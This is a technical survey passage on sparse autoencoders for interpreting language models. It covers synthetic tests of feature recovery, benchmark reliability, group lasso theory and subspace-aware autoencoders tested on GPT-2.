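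A smaller synthetic test suggests that separate training runs can make the same mistakes. Wang and colleagues generated data from 100 atoms in 80 dimensions, with 5 active and some much more frequent than others. They compared standard TopK SAEs with a variant that trains the latents in a fixed order of priority. The ordered SAEs had an average cosine of 0.81 with the true atoms and 0.66 with one another. If two learned atoms each have a cosine of 0.81 with the true atom but miss it in unrelated directions, their cosine with each other is about $0.81^2 = 0.66$, so the ordered result is what independent errors would produce. The standard SAEs had a cosine of only 0.48 with the true atoms, which by the same rule would give 0.23 between runs, but the measured value was 0.57. Uneven quality among the atoms and the matching procedure may explain part of the excess, but the standard runs probably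 also made some of the same mistakes.

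## Tests of trained sparse autoencoders against known features

Researchers can't check an SAE against a language model's true atoms because nobody has a list of them, and agreement between training runs is only indirect evidence. They can make the comparison directly if they generate the data themselves. They choose a dictionary, draw sparse codes, multiply the two and train an SAE on the resulting vectors alone. A failure on such data is more informative than a success, because the data fit the sparse linear model exactly and real activations may not.

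### What the usual measures can miss

The simplest measure is the *best cosine*, which is the highest cosine between a true feature and any learned atom. What counts as a high value depends on the number of dimensions. The best cosine is typically about 0.34 for 256 random atoms in 64 dimensions, compared with about 0.13 for 4,096 random atoms in 768 dimensions. One atom can also be the best match for several features. For example, an atom midway between two perpendicular features has a cosine of 0.71 with both.

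*One-to-one matching*, which the MCC also uses, avoids this by giving each feature a separate atom. But the average cosine of the matched pairs can hide a mixture of perfect and useless atoms. Counting the pairs with a cosine above 0.95 instead scores 0.94 the same as 0.3. Neither figure measures the encoder, so a latent with a perfect atom may still fire on the wrong inputs.

One test of the encoder compares when a latent fires with when its matched feature is present. Suppose a latent fires 10 times, 8 of them correctly, and the feature occurs 16 times. Its *precision* is 0.8, its *recall* is 0.5, and their harmonic mean, the *F1 score*, is 0.62. *Code density*, the share of latents active on an average input, measures only how many latents fire. A TopK SAE can have the right density by construction and still activate mostly the wrong latents, as one did in Barin-Pacela and colleagues'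 experiments. Density also counts a barely active latent the same as a strongly active one.

### An experiment in which no dictionary was recovered

Levine's research agenda specifies an experiment to map where SAEs stop recovering a known dictionary and start merging features that occur together. Plascencia (2026) ran part of this experiment in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* and found neither recovery nor merging.

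The data have 256 features with random directions in 64 dimensions. Each feature is normally on with probability 1/32, at a strength between 1 and 2, so about eight are on at once. The features form 128 pairs, and a chosen fraction of the pairs are *nested*, meaning the second feature (the child) can be on only when the first (the parent) is. A nested child is on with probability 1/1024. When all pairs are nested, about four features are on at once on average.

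The SAEs are plain ReLU models with an $\ell_1$ penalty. Levine's full grid has 165 cells, which combine eleven nesting fractions, five penalties and three dictionary sizes (128, 256 and 512 latents), with 20 random starts per cell. Plascencia followed the specification exactly in ten cells, which gave 200 trained SAEs. Each of the 200,000 training updates used all 262,144 data vectors.

An SAE counted as recovering the dictionary if each of the 256 features had its own atom with a cosine of at least 0.95 to that feature. An atom counted as a merge if it lay within 0.05 of a positive mixture of two features and had a cosine of at most 0.9 with each of them.

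None of the 200 SAEs recovered the dictionary, and none contained a merge, although theory for a single nested pair predicts merging. Only 44 matched any feature, and the average share of matched features was between 0 and 3.6 per cent in each cell. Yet the reconstruction error was at most about 0.1 per cent of the data's squared length. The codes were 10 to 28 times too dense. Plascencia calls this combination the *diffuse phase*.

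The five cells with 256 latents and half the pairs nested show the effect of the penalty. About six features were active on an average input.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Median best cosine | Features with a best cosine of 0.90 or more | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.47 | 2 | 80 |
| 0.0003 | 0.51 | 10 | 75 |
| 0.001 | 0.57 | 15 | 78 |
| 0.003 | 0.73 | 23 | 115 |
| 0.01 | 0.58 | 0 | 122 |

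Doubling the dictionary to 512 latents at $\lambda = 0.001$ raised the median best cosine from 0.57 to 0.71 and produced the 3.6 per cent figure. Plascencia varied nesting at only one penalty, where it made little difference.

#### Longer training and a different optimiser

Plascencia checked two ordinary explanations on the cell with the highest median cosine. Doubling the number of updates raised that cosine only from 0.727 to 0.729, so the SAEs were not slowly approaching the true dictionary. Replacing the full-data updates with random batches of 4,096 vectors, which is closer to normal practice, gave 0.739 in about a sixty-fourth of the time.

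That speed made it practical to run the whole grid, so Plascencia trained all 3,300 SAEs with small batches and again found no recoveries and no merges. A third of them had only 128 atoms and could not have recovered 256 features. Among the rest, the highest average share of matched features in any cell was 4.6 per cent.

#### Why the codes were so dense

In all ten of the original cells, the average code had more active latents than the data had dimensions, which makes the near-perfect reconstruction much less impressive. A ReLU SAE can reproduce any 64-dimensional vector with 128 latents without learning anything about the data. It needs two latents per axis, one for positive values and one for negative, and half are active on any given input.

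The training loss may even be lower for such a code than for the true one. In the cells with six active features, even if an SAE has the true atoms, uses them as its encoder weights and fires exactly the right latents, each active latent still picks up interference from the other five features. This interference has a mean square of about $5 \times \tfrac73 / 64 \approx 0.18$, where $\tfrac73$ is the mean squared strength of an active feature, and over six latents it adds about 0.55 to the loss. The code with two latents per axis has no reconstruction error, but its coefficients add up to about 23, compared with 9 for the true code, which adds about $14\lambda$ to its penalty. At $\lambda = 0.01$, the strongest penalty in the grid, that is 0.14. By this rough estimate, $\lambda$ would have to be near 0.04 before the true code had the lower loss. A better encoder would reduce that figure,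 but the estimate suggests why more training did not help.

#### How far the result extends

The experiment covers one SAE architecture on one random dictionary of 256 features in 64 dimensions. If Barin-Pacela and colleagues' rule of $2k\ln(p/k)$ dimensions extends to this case, an $\ell_1$ solver given the dictionary would need about 55 dimensions for eight active features, so the 64 available are barely enough. Learning the dictionary is harder. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) reviews proofs that gradient training can recover a dictionary in shallow autoencoders, but these typically assume independent codes and low coherence. The coherence here is far from low, since the largest cosine between features in a random dictionary of this size is usually about 0.5.

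Even at a cosine of 0.90, a looser standard than full recovery, the best of the ten cells had a close atom for only 34 of the 256 features, so the strict thresholds matter less. An atom that mixes three or more features need not meet the definition of a merge, so the atoms may be heavily mixed even though none counts as a merge. Nesting a pair also makes the child rarer, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of nesting from the effect of rarity.

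### The wrong number of active latents

Other studies find much better recovery, along with more specific failures. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, generated data from 50 features with correlated activations and orthogonal directions in 100 dimensions, with 11 active on average. They used BatchTopK SAEs with 50 latents, fixing the average number of active latents over a batch. When this average was 11, matching the data, the SAE learned every feature. At 18, some latents mixed features but many were still correct. At 5, every latent mixed features.

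This mixing lowers reconstruction error. Suppose two perpendicular features have strength 1 when present, only one latent may fire, and 30 per cent of inputs contain the first feature alone, 30 per cent the second alone and 30 per cent both. With the true atoms, the reconstruction omits one feature whenever both are present, so the average squared error is 0.30. Tilting the first atom to $(0.85, 0.53)$ makes the reconstruction slightly worse for the first feature alone but much better for the pair, and the average error falls to 0.11.

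In the 50-feature data, the mixed SAE with 5 active latents had an error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary restricted to 5 active latents. A researcher who compared SAEs by their reconstruction at a given sparsity would therefore reject the correct one. In a smaller test with five features, the atoms moved away from the true dictionary even when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso began training there but allowed 1.8 active latents instead of 2. The atoms gained positive components of features that tended to occur with their own, and negative components of features that tended not to.

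The right number of active latents for language models is unknown. In SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on layers of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, a few latents predicted single properties best when about 200 were active in total. Many published SAEs have fewer than 100 active, which may be too few, but the number that best predicts labelled properties may not be the number of features the network uses.

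### Too few latents

A dictionary with too few atoms causes a similar problem, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso call *hedging* in *Feature Hedging* (2025). They trained an SAE with a single latent on two perpendicular features. When the features were independent, the latent learned the more common one correctly. When the second feature occurred only with the first, the latent's atom took on a component of the second about a quarter as large as its component of the first. When the two tended not to occur together, the component of the second was negative. With a latent for each feature, the SAE learned both correctly even when they were correlated, as long as neither occurred only with the other.

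To test for hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it alongside an unchanged copy. If an old atom had included a component of a missing feature, it should lose that component once a new latent represents the feature. They measured how much more the old atoms shifted along the new atoms than along random directions. The shift was largest in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer and remained above zero at 65,536. The trend with size is convincing, but the remaining shift is harder to interpret. Atoms probably drift mostly in directions where the activations vary a lot, and new latents also tend to lie in those directions, so random directions may be too low a baseline.

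Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove that under certain conditions, dictionaries with too few atoms still approximately recover the most common features if they are near-optimal and have the right sparsity. In SAEs trained on two text-embedding models, about 70 per cent of the features found with 4,096 latents had matches in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents. These results are compatible with hedging, because an atom that includes a second feature at a quarter of the first's size still has a cosine of 0.97 with the first, so it would pass most matching tests. Persistence across sizes, like agreement between seeds, does not establish that a feature is a true one.

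### A larger and more realistic test

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a standard data set that combines these difficulties. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with 34 active on average. A few features are common and most are rare, as with words. About two thirds belong to trees, in which a child feature can be active only when its parent is, and siblings are never active together. There are also weak correlations between features. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, because SAEs for language models presumably also have fewer latents than the model has features.

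The Matryoshka SAE, which trains nested subsets of its latents to reconstruct the input on their own, did best of the five kinds of SAE, but its average F1 score peaked at only about 0.88. Logistic regression trained with the true labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so a linear classifier can recover most of the information that the SAEs missed.

SAEs that select their latents one at a time by matching pursuit reconstructed the data best but matched the true features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs reconstructed the data even better, while their atoms and codes got worse. They apparently reduced the error by using accidental overlaps between features, so a stronger encoder can make the dictionary worse.

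Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck is the SAEs and their training rather than the linear representation hypothesis. Their data show that SAEs can fail when the hypothesis is true, but not that the hypothesis is true of language models. Some of the shortfall also arises because the SAEs have one latent for every four features.

### Why the results differ so much

| | Features / dimensions | Average active features | Latents | Outcome |
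|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plascencia | 256 / 64 | 4 to 8 | 128 to 512 | at most 4.6% matched |
| *Sparse but Wrong* | 50 / 100 | 11 | 50 | all recovered at the right sparsity |
| *Feature Hedging* | 2 / 50 | under 1 | 1 or 2 | mixed with one latent, correct with two |
| *SynthSAEBench* | 16,384 / 768 | 34 | 4,096 | F1 up to 0.88 |

The diffuse phase also appeared with 256 and 512 latents for 256 features, so hedging cannot explain it. Dense codes are a more likely cause. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso fixed or tuned the number of active latents. Even the plain $\ell_1$ SAEs in *SynthSAEBench* had a controller that adjusted the penalty until between 15 and 45 latents were active. But Plascencia's penalties left 75 or more latents active for about six active features. The ReLU SAE that Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained also failed, and it too had far too many active latents.

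The overlap between features also differs. Perpendicular features cause no interference, so the objective does not favor a dense code. But overlap alone does not prevent learning, since Barin-Pacela and colleagues' TopK SAEs learned 100 overlapping features well. The same method failed with 5,000 features, which shows that the right density is not enough by itself. Training a TopK SAE on Plascencia's data would distinguish between the two explanations, and Plascencia lists other SAE variants among the next steps.

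### A classical algorithm with similar scores

If SAE training is the weak point, an older algorithm might do better on real activations. The Stanford AI Lab recalls that Bricken and colleagues chose SAEs in 2023 partly because they scale to very large data sets. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *DB-KSVD*, largely removed that obstacle for *KSVD*, an algorithm that Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein published in 2006. It alternates between two steps:

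1. With the dictionary fixed, code each data vector by matching pursuit, using at most $k$ atoms.
2. For each atom, take the vectors that use it, subtract what the other atoms contribute, and replace the atom with the single direction that best fits the remainder.

Valentin and colleagues process the data in batches and update many atoms in parallel. Learning 4,096 atoms from 2.6 million Gemma-2-2B activation vectors took about 8 minutes, compared with an estimated 30 days or more for the original algorithm.

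Valentin and colleagues then scored the dictionaries on six measures from SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for SAEs. DB-KSVD beat the plain ReLU SAE on nearly all of them and was generally competitive with newer SAEs, except on automated interpretability. Many of DB-KSVD's atoms were almost exact duplicates of others. Valentin and colleagues suggest that DB-KSVD and SAEs may score alike, despite being such different methods, because both are close to the theoretical limit.

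The scores could also be alike because the tests cannot distinguish good dictionaries from mediocre ones. Korznikov and colleagues' partly random SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on similar tests, even though the partly random SAEs are clearly not near a theoretical limit.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) provides more direct evidence. One of the six measures, *spurious correlation removal*, starts with a classifier trained on data where two properties always coincide. The score is how much of the resulting bias disappears when one switches off the latents linked to the unwanted property. On *SynthSAEBench* data, a perfect dictionary scored below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. With 500 latents switched off, better dictionaries tended to score worse.

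*Sparse probing*, which predicts a property from a few latents, was more accurate for SAEs that matched the true atoms better, but its accuracy neared the maximum before the match was close. With 16 latents per prediction, accuracy on single features exceeded 0.99 for almost every SAE, while the average cosine similarity of matched atoms ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE on Gemma-2-2B, each from three random starts. Only 7 of 34 measures reliably distinguished differences between the variants from the effects of the random start, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. The measures agreed more when the SAEs were very different, with an average rank correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.08 for the similar variants.

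SAEBench can therefore detect large differences, and DB-KSVD is probably not far better or worse than the leading SAEs at what the benchmark measures. But their similar scores are poor evidence that both are near a limit, especially since every SAE in *SynthSAEBench* fell well short of the supervised classifiers. Running DB-KSVD on the *SynthSAEBench* data would be a better test. DB-KSVD may also do poorly there, since matching-pursuit SAEs did and it computes its codes in the same way, although it updates its atoms differently.

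## Group lasso and features that span several dimensions

In all the synthetic tests so far, each known feature was a single direction. But language models also have features that a single direction cannot describe, such as the days of the week, which they represent as a circle. The *group lasso* is the classical method for such features. It divides the atoms into groups and keeps or drops each group as a whole, so one group can represent a feature with several dimensions.

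### Shrinking a whole group at once

Let $z_g$ be the coefficients of the atoms in group $g$. The group lasso minimises

$$\tfrac12\|x - Dz\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_g \|z_g\|_2 ,$$

so the penalty on each group is the Euclidean length of its coefficients. If every group contains one atom, this is the ordinary lasso. Bakin proposed the penalty in 1999, and Yuan and Lin (2006), in *Model selection and estimation in regression with grouped variables*, developed it for regression problems in which several variables describe one factor. A patient's blood type, for example, takes several yes-or-no variables, and it makes little sense to keep some of them and drop the rest.

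Yuan and Lin give a simple update for groups whose atoms are orthonormal. Let $\beta_g$ hold the inner products of the group's atoms with whatever the other groups leave unexplained. Then, if all groups have the same weight,

$$z_g = \max\!\left(1 - \frac{\lambda}{\|\beta_g\|_2},\, 0\right)\beta_g .$$

The vector $\beta_g = (3, 4)$ has length 5. With $\lambda = 1$, the group lasso shortens it by 1, which multiplies both numbers by 0.8 and gives $(2.4, 3.2)$, in the same direction. The ordinary lasso subtracts 1 from each number and gives $(2, 3)$, which is turned about 3 degrees towards the nearer axis. If the length of $\beta_g$ is below $\lambda$, the group lasso sets the whole group to zero.

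Suppose that a network stores the weekdays on a circle of radius 5, where direction distinguishes one day from another. One day is at $(5, 0)$ and the next is near $(3, 4)$. The $\ell_1$ penalty is 5 for the first day and about 7 for the second, but this difference comes only from where the analyst put the axes. The group penalty is 5 for both.

Because of the same symmetry, the data can at best identify a group's subspace, not the axes inside it. Rotating the group's atoms within their subspace, and the coefficients to match, changes neither the reconstruction nor the penalty. Yuan and Lin wanted this property because the choice of factors should not depend on how a statistician codes them. For an analyst of networks, it means that a single latent in such a group has no meaning by itself, because its value is a coordinate along an arbitrary axis.

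### Guarantees for known groups

Yuan and Lin did not prove that the method finds the right groups. Bach (2007), in *Consistency of the Group Lasso and Multiple Kernel Learning*, supplied a condition that extends the lasso's irrepresentable condition. Let $D_T$ contain the atoms of the active groups, and let $u$ list each active group's coefficients after scaling them to length one. With equal weights, the condition is that every inactive group $D_i$ satisfies

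$$\left\| D_i^\top D_T (D_T^\top D_T)^{-1} u \right\|_2 < 1 .$$

When every group has size one, $u$ is the list of signs and the condition is the earlier one for the lasso. If the condition holds, the group lasso finds the right groups with probability tending to one as the amount of data grows. If the left side exceeds 1 for some inactive group, no choice of $\lambda$ gives both the right groups and the right coefficients in the limit. If it is exactly 1, either outcome is possible. Bach called the result "rather disappointing" for the practical selection of groups, and proposed a second pass that sets each group's weight from a first estimate. This two-step version succeeds even when the condition fails.

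Neither result covers superposition. In Bach's regression setting, each new observation adds a dimension to the atoms while the number of groups stays fixed, and no variable may be a linear combination of the others. With many observations, there are far more dimensions than atoms, whereas an overcomplete dictionary has more atoms than dimensions.

Huang and Zhang (2009), in *The Benefit of Group Sparsity*, allow more atoms than dimensions and ask when groups beat the plain lasso. Suppose that $k$ coefficients are non-zero, and that covering them takes $g$ of the $M$ groups, which together contain $K$ atoms. Leaving out constants, their bounds on the squared error of the recovered code grow with

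$$K + g \ln M \quad \text{for the group lasso, and} \quad k \ln p \quad \text{for the lasso.}$$

The lasso has to locate each active coefficient among all $p$ atoms, whereas the group lasso has to locate only the active groups. But $K$ then counts every atom in a chosen group, even those not needed to represent the data.

With 4,096 groups of six atoms and 20 groups active, the expression for the group lasso is about 286. The expression for the plain lasso is about 1,213 if the true code uses all six atoms in each active group, which strongly favours the group lasso. If the code uses only one atom in each, the plain lasso's expression falls to about 202, which is the smaller bound.

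### What goes wrong with the wrong groups

Huang and Zhang confirmed this in simulations with 512 atoms, 192 dimensions and 64 non-zero coefficients. When the coefficients exactly filled 16 groups of four, the relative error in one example was 0.04 for the group lasso and 0.34 for the lasso. They then used groups of 16, where on average a quarter of the coefficients in each selected group were truly non-zero. The group lasso's error rose to 0.67, while the lasso's was 0.36. Averages over 100 runs showed the same pattern.

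The failure comes from the shape of the penalty inside an active group. If $\beta_g = (3, 0.2)$ and $\lambda = 1$, the lasso returns $(2, 0)$. The group lasso returns roughly $(2, 0.13)$, because once the first atom is active, a small coefficient on the second adds almost nothing to the length of the vector. An unrelated atom can therefore pick up noise or interference whenever another atom in the group is active.

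Putting related atoms in different groups causes another problem. If the two axes of the weekday circle fall in separate groups, and the other atoms in those groups are off, the penalty on the circle is again $|z_1| + |z_2|$. It then distorts directions as the lasso does, and unrelated atoms in both groups can become active.

Huang and Zhang found that the group lasso favours large groups, even when each group's penalty is multiplied by the square root of its size, as is common. It did worse than the lasso when all the active features were single atoms in a dictionary that also contained large groups. A language model may well have a few circular features among many one-dimensional ones, and nobody knows the group sizes in advance.

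### Block coherence and twenty active groups

Eldar, Kuppinger and Bölcskei (2009), in *Compressed Sensing of Block-Sparse Signals*, carried the coherence guarantee over to groups. Suppose that the atoms within each group are orthonormal, and let $\mu_S$ be the largest cosine between any direction in one group's subspace and any direction in another's. Their *block coherence* is this number divided by the group size. If a code has $s$ active groups and

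$$s < \tfrac12\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu_S}\right),$$

then basis pursuit recovers it exactly if it uses the group penalty, and so does orthogonal matching pursuit if it adds a whole group at each step. The formula is the one for single atoms, except that it counts groups. It assumes a known dictionary, known groups and no noise, and correlated atoms within a group make the guarantee weaker.

As with single atoms, geometry limits how small $\mu_S$ can be. *On block coherence of frames* (2013) connects the limit to the problem of packing subspaces as far apart as possible. For $M$ groups of $r$ atoms in $m$ dimensions, averaging the squared overlaps over all pairs of groups gives

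$$\mu_S \ge \sqrt{\frac{Mr - m}{m(M-1)}} ,$$

which becomes the Welch bound when $r = 1$.

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained an autoencoder with 4,096 groups of six atoms on a 768-dimensional layer of GPT-2 Small. At that size, $\mu_S$ is at least 0.087, so the guarantee covers at most 6 active groups, while the autoencoder uses 20. Grouping still helps, because the ordinary guarantee for the same 24,576 atoms covers at most 14 active atoms, or two complete groups.

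Learned groups are much less evenly spread than the bound allows. Dalili and Mahdavi measured the overlaps among the 500 most active groups of a smaller version with 2,048 groups, 10 active at a time. The largest cosine between two groups had a median of 0.13 across pairs, but it exceeded 0.5 in about one pair in 600. A single such pair reduces the guarantee to one active group. Recovery may still succeed on most inputs, as with single atoms.

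### An unsuccessful attempt to find circles

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Joshua Engels and colleagues found circular representations of weekdays and months by training an ordinary SAE and then clustering its latents. A follow-up project tried to build the groups into the SAE, and *Negative Results on Group SAEs* explains why the project was abandoned after about three months.

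The project began with synthetic data made from 1,600 circles (strictly, ellipses) in 200 dimensions. Each circle was the set of points $a\cos\theta + b\sin\theta$ for two random unit vectors $a$ and $b$. Each data vector included any given circle with probability 1/100, so it was the sum of about 16 random points from different circles.

A ReLU SAE can reproduce a plane with four latents, two per axis. Ordinary SAEs with 12,800 and 25,600 latents placed their atoms in the correct planes but recovered only about half the variance. The larger SAE had about twice as many atoms per plane as the smaller one, which is feature splitting in a setting where the true features are known.

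The group version paired the latents and replaced the $\ell_1$ penalty with the group penalty. Each pair learned atoms from a single circle's plane, as intended, but both atoms were the same vector. Duplicating an atom lowers the penalty because coefficients of 1 on each of two identical atoms have length 1.41, while a coefficient of 2 on one atom has length 2 and produces the same reconstruction. Yuan and Lin's formula avoids this duplication because it requires orthonormal atoms within each group. In the project, adding a penalty on positive inner products within a pair fixed the problem by making the two atoms perpendicular.

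The SAEs also learned several pairs for each circle, a problem the project never solved. The design probably made this unavoidable. If codes cannot be negative, two perpendicular atoms cover only a quarter of their plane, so a whole circle needs either four pairs or combinations of pairs.

On layer 7 of GPT-2, the group SAE explained slightly more variance than a ReLU SAE at the same sparsity, and the two latents in a pair often fired together. However, the pairs showed little interesting two-dimensional structure. The project also examined the 25 latents most active on month names. The circle of months appeared in the reconstructions of both kinds of SAE, and both needed many latents to span it. Ordinary latents mostly fired on one month each, while grouped latents often fired on several neighbouring months. About half of the 25 grouped latents had their partner among the 25. This suggests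 that the penalty partly worked as intended, though it did not produce one group per circle. Gated and TopK encoders did not improve the explained variance, and TopK worked especially badly.

### Learning the groups

Fixed groups raise the question of how related atoms end up in the same group. In one test, the project took a group SAE trained on synthetic data, shuffled its atoms among the groups and continued training. The SAE did not restore the correct groups. The loss is lower when two related atoms share a group, but an atom's group depends on its position in a list, which gradient descent cannot change. To regroup, atoms would have to turn into one another, which would probably make the reconstruction worse along the way.

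The collaborators considered several remedies. The simplest was to periodically reassign latents to groups according to how often they fire together, but nobody tried it. One collaborator, Jannik Brinkmann, suggested treating any run of consecutive active latents as a group, which allows groups of different sizes. This did not appear promising either.

A third idea was to give each latent a position on a map and group the latents by distance. The project tested it on a simple table of items instead of an SAE. Items that occurred together attracted each other until they were within a distance of 0.1, and other items repelled each other up to a distance of 1. When only one pair occurred at a time, the pairs separated cleanly. When each pair occurred independently with probability 0.1, the true partners still ended up close together, but chance co-occurrences pulled the arrangement into a ring.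 In a language model, unrelated features occur together on every token, so this problem would be hard to avoid.

*Negative Results on Group SAEs* also questions the goal. A group of latents with related meanings might be one multi-dimensional feature or several one-dimensional features that tend to occur together, and there are few known circular features to check against. There may also be more curved structures than concepts. For example, a dictionary with one atom per vocabulary token reproduces a model's token embeddings perfectly, but the embeddings may contain many more multi-dimensional structures than there are tokens.

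### Why ordinary autoencoders might split a subspace

Dalili and Mahdavi call their design a *subspace-aware sparse autoencoder* (SASA). They motivate it with two arguments that ordinary SAEs must split multi-dimensional features, or that training at least favors splitting them.

The first is a count of atoms. If only one atom may be active on a circle, each atom covers a line through the centre, assuming that its coefficient can have either sign. Sixteen evenly spaced lines keep the error below 10 per cent of the radius. Keeping it below 1 per cent takes 158. In general, for a feature with $d$ dimensions and length $t$, and a budget of $k$ active atoms for that feature, the number of atoms needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ is at least

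$$C \left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k},$$

where $C$ does not depend on $\varepsilon$. For a six-dimensional feature with one active atom, the exponent is 5, so cutting the error by a factor of ten multiplies the bound by 100,000. With three active atoms the exponent is 1. With six, a basis is enough and the problem disappears.

This bound is correct but explains less than it may seem to. It applies only when the feature is represented with fewer active atoms than it has dimensions, which for a circle means a single atom. An SAE with 120 active latents can easily use two for the circle. The bound also requires the feature to take a continuous range of directions. Seven fixed weekday vectors would need only seven atoms, although real activations for a weekday vary with context.

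The other argument concerns the $\ell_1$ penalty and applies even to a circle. Suppose the data vector is $(3, 4)$, $\lambda = 1$, and the atoms are the two axes. The lasso returns $(2, 3)$ and leaves a residual of $(1, 1)$, so the objective is $1 + 5 = 6$. Suppose we then add an atom along the diagonal, $(0.71, 0.71)$. Its inner product with the residual is 1.41, which exceeds $\lambda$, so activating it reduces the error by more than it increases the penalty. The new optimum uses 3.66 of the diagonal atom and 0.41 of the second axis, and the objective falls to 4.66. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that, for small enough $\lambda$, adding any direction in the subspace other than the basis directions lowers the average objective, even though the basis already spans the subspace.

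Adding more directions lowers the cost further, down to a limit of 4.5, which an atom pointing exactly along $(3, 4)$ would reach. The group lasso solution $(2.4, 3.2)$ has the same cost with only two atoms. The $\ell_1$ penalty can match the group penalty on a whole circle only with an atom for every direction, so it encourages splitting. This fits the results on synthetic circles, where a larger ReLU SAE learned more atoms per plane. The argument does not cover TopK SAEs, as Dalili and Mahdavi acknowledge.

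They also trained SAEs on synthetic data with 256 features of between 1 and 16 dimensions, four of them active at a time. With 64 active latents, a TopK SAE used about 8 atoms for each four-dimensional feature and 32 for each 16-dimensional one. That is two per dimension, the number expected when coefficients cannot be negative, so there was no excess splitting. With 32 active latents, the SAE spread the 16-dimensional features over 647 atoms on average and explained only 47 per cent of their variance, but it still used 8 atoms for the four-dimensional features. Splitting in TopK SAEs therefore appears to depend on having too few active latents, which is unlikely for a two-dimensional feature such as a circle.

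### How the subspace-aware autoencoder works

SASA has $M$ groups of $r$ latents and processes an activation vector in three steps:

1. A linear encoder computes $r$ numbers for each group, which may be positive or negative.
2. A gate keeps the $s$ groups whose numbers have the greatest Euclidean length and sets the rest to zero.
3. The decoder multiplies the surviving numbers by their atoms and adds up the results.

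The training loss contains the reconstruction error and a penalty on the *nuclear norm* of each group's matrix $D_g E_g$, where $E_g$ is the group's encoder and $D_g$ holds its atoms. The nuclear norm is the sum of the matrix's singular values, and penalizing it discourages a group from using more dimensions than it needs. A third term trains latents that have stopped firing.

Several of these choices address the difficulties of the earlier project. Signed coefficients let one group cover an entire plane. Duplicating an atom no longer lowers the loss, because the length of the code is not penalized and the nuclear norm depends only on the product of encoder and decoder. Each group has six or eight latents instead of two. But the analyst still fixes the number and size of the groups in advance, and SASA cannot move atoms between them.

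The nuclear norm only partly corrects for groups that have more dimensions than their features need. In a synthetic test with groups of ten, it reduced the effective number of dimensions in groups representing one-dimensional features from 7.1 to 4.2. Groups representing eight-dimensional features stayed near 8.

#### A recovery theorem for one feature

Dalili and Mahdavi prove that minimising SASA's objective gives the right answer in a simple case. The data contain a single feature, spread evenly over a sphere of radius $t$ in a $d$-dimensional subspace. Each group has at least $d$ latents, one group is active at a time, and the weight on the nuclear norm lies between 0 and $t^2/d$. Every global minimum then uses one group for almost all inputs, and that group's subspace is exactly the feature's. If two groups divided the sphere, the data in each part would still vary in all $d$ dimensions,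 so both groups would need $d$ dimensions and the penalty would apply to both.

The theorem describes the best possible solution but does not show that training reaches it. It also doesn't cover superposition, where the gate has to select the right groups from a sum of several features. For that case, Dalili and Mahdavi point to a guarantee by Eldar and colleagues, but it applies to a solver that knows the true dictionary and selects one group at a time. SASA selects all its groups in a single pass, and nobody has proved that it selects the right ones. With 20 active features, the guarantee would also require a subspace coherence below 0.026, which is impossible for 4,096 six-dimensional features in 768 dimensions, though there may be fewer true features or they may have fewer dimensions.

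O'Neill and colleagues' rank argument also applies here, so SASA cannot return the exact code for every combination of groups, though it may still identify which groups are active.

The synthetic test with 256 features offers some evidence that the approach works when four features overlap. With groups of 16 latents, SASA used an average of 1.2 groups to represent each 16-dimensional feature and explained 96 per cent of its variance. With groups of eight and a tighter budget of 32 coefficients, it used 2.1 groups per feature and explained 83 per cent of the variance, compared with 47 per cent for the TopK SAE. Dalili and Mahdavi switched off the nuclear norm in this test, so the grouping alone produced these results.

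### Results on GPT-2 and Mistral-7B

Dalili and Mahdavi compared SASA with TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on GPT-2. All had 24,576 atoms and about 120 active coefficients, and all were trained on 300 million tokens.

| Measure | SASA | Best of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive performance preserved | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| First-letter absorption, average | 11.3% | 21.7% |
| Concept-family absorption, average | 23.9% | 46.4% |
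| Identifying the member of a family | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Automated interpretability | 83.2% | 88.4% |

The first row shows how well GPT-2 predicts the next token when the reconstruction replaces the real activations. Setting the activations to zero scores 0 per cent, and using the originals scores 100 per cent. SASA falls 1.3 points short of 100, about four times the shortfall of the best SAE. Dalili and Mahdavi suggest that SASA's interpretability score is lower because a group covering several related values is harder to describe in one explanation.

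The absorption tests measure how much of a concept's representation falls to latents other than the main ones for that concept. The first-letter test scored SASA's latents individually, as it did for the other SAEs. SASA's advantage on this test depends on the settings: with 60 active coefficients, BatchTopK had a lower average at the same dictionary size, and TopK did at half that size. For families such as weekdays, countries and colours, SASA had the lowest average at every size and sparsity tested, but that test compared a whole group of six SASA atoms with a single latent from the other SAEs. With groups of two, SASA's family absorption was 43.4 per cent, only slightly below the 46.4 per cent of the best other SAE, so most of the improvement came from making the groups wider.

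The test of family members also favours groups. One task was to identify which weekday a text mentioned from the coefficients of one SASA group or of up to six SAE latents. A latent qualified only if it fired on at least half of the family's examples. A latent for Monday alone would not qualify, because it would fire on only about a seventh of the weekday examples, even though a set of such latents would identify the day very well. When the limit rose to 24 atoms, SASA scored 94.8 per cent and the best SAE scored 86.7 per cent.

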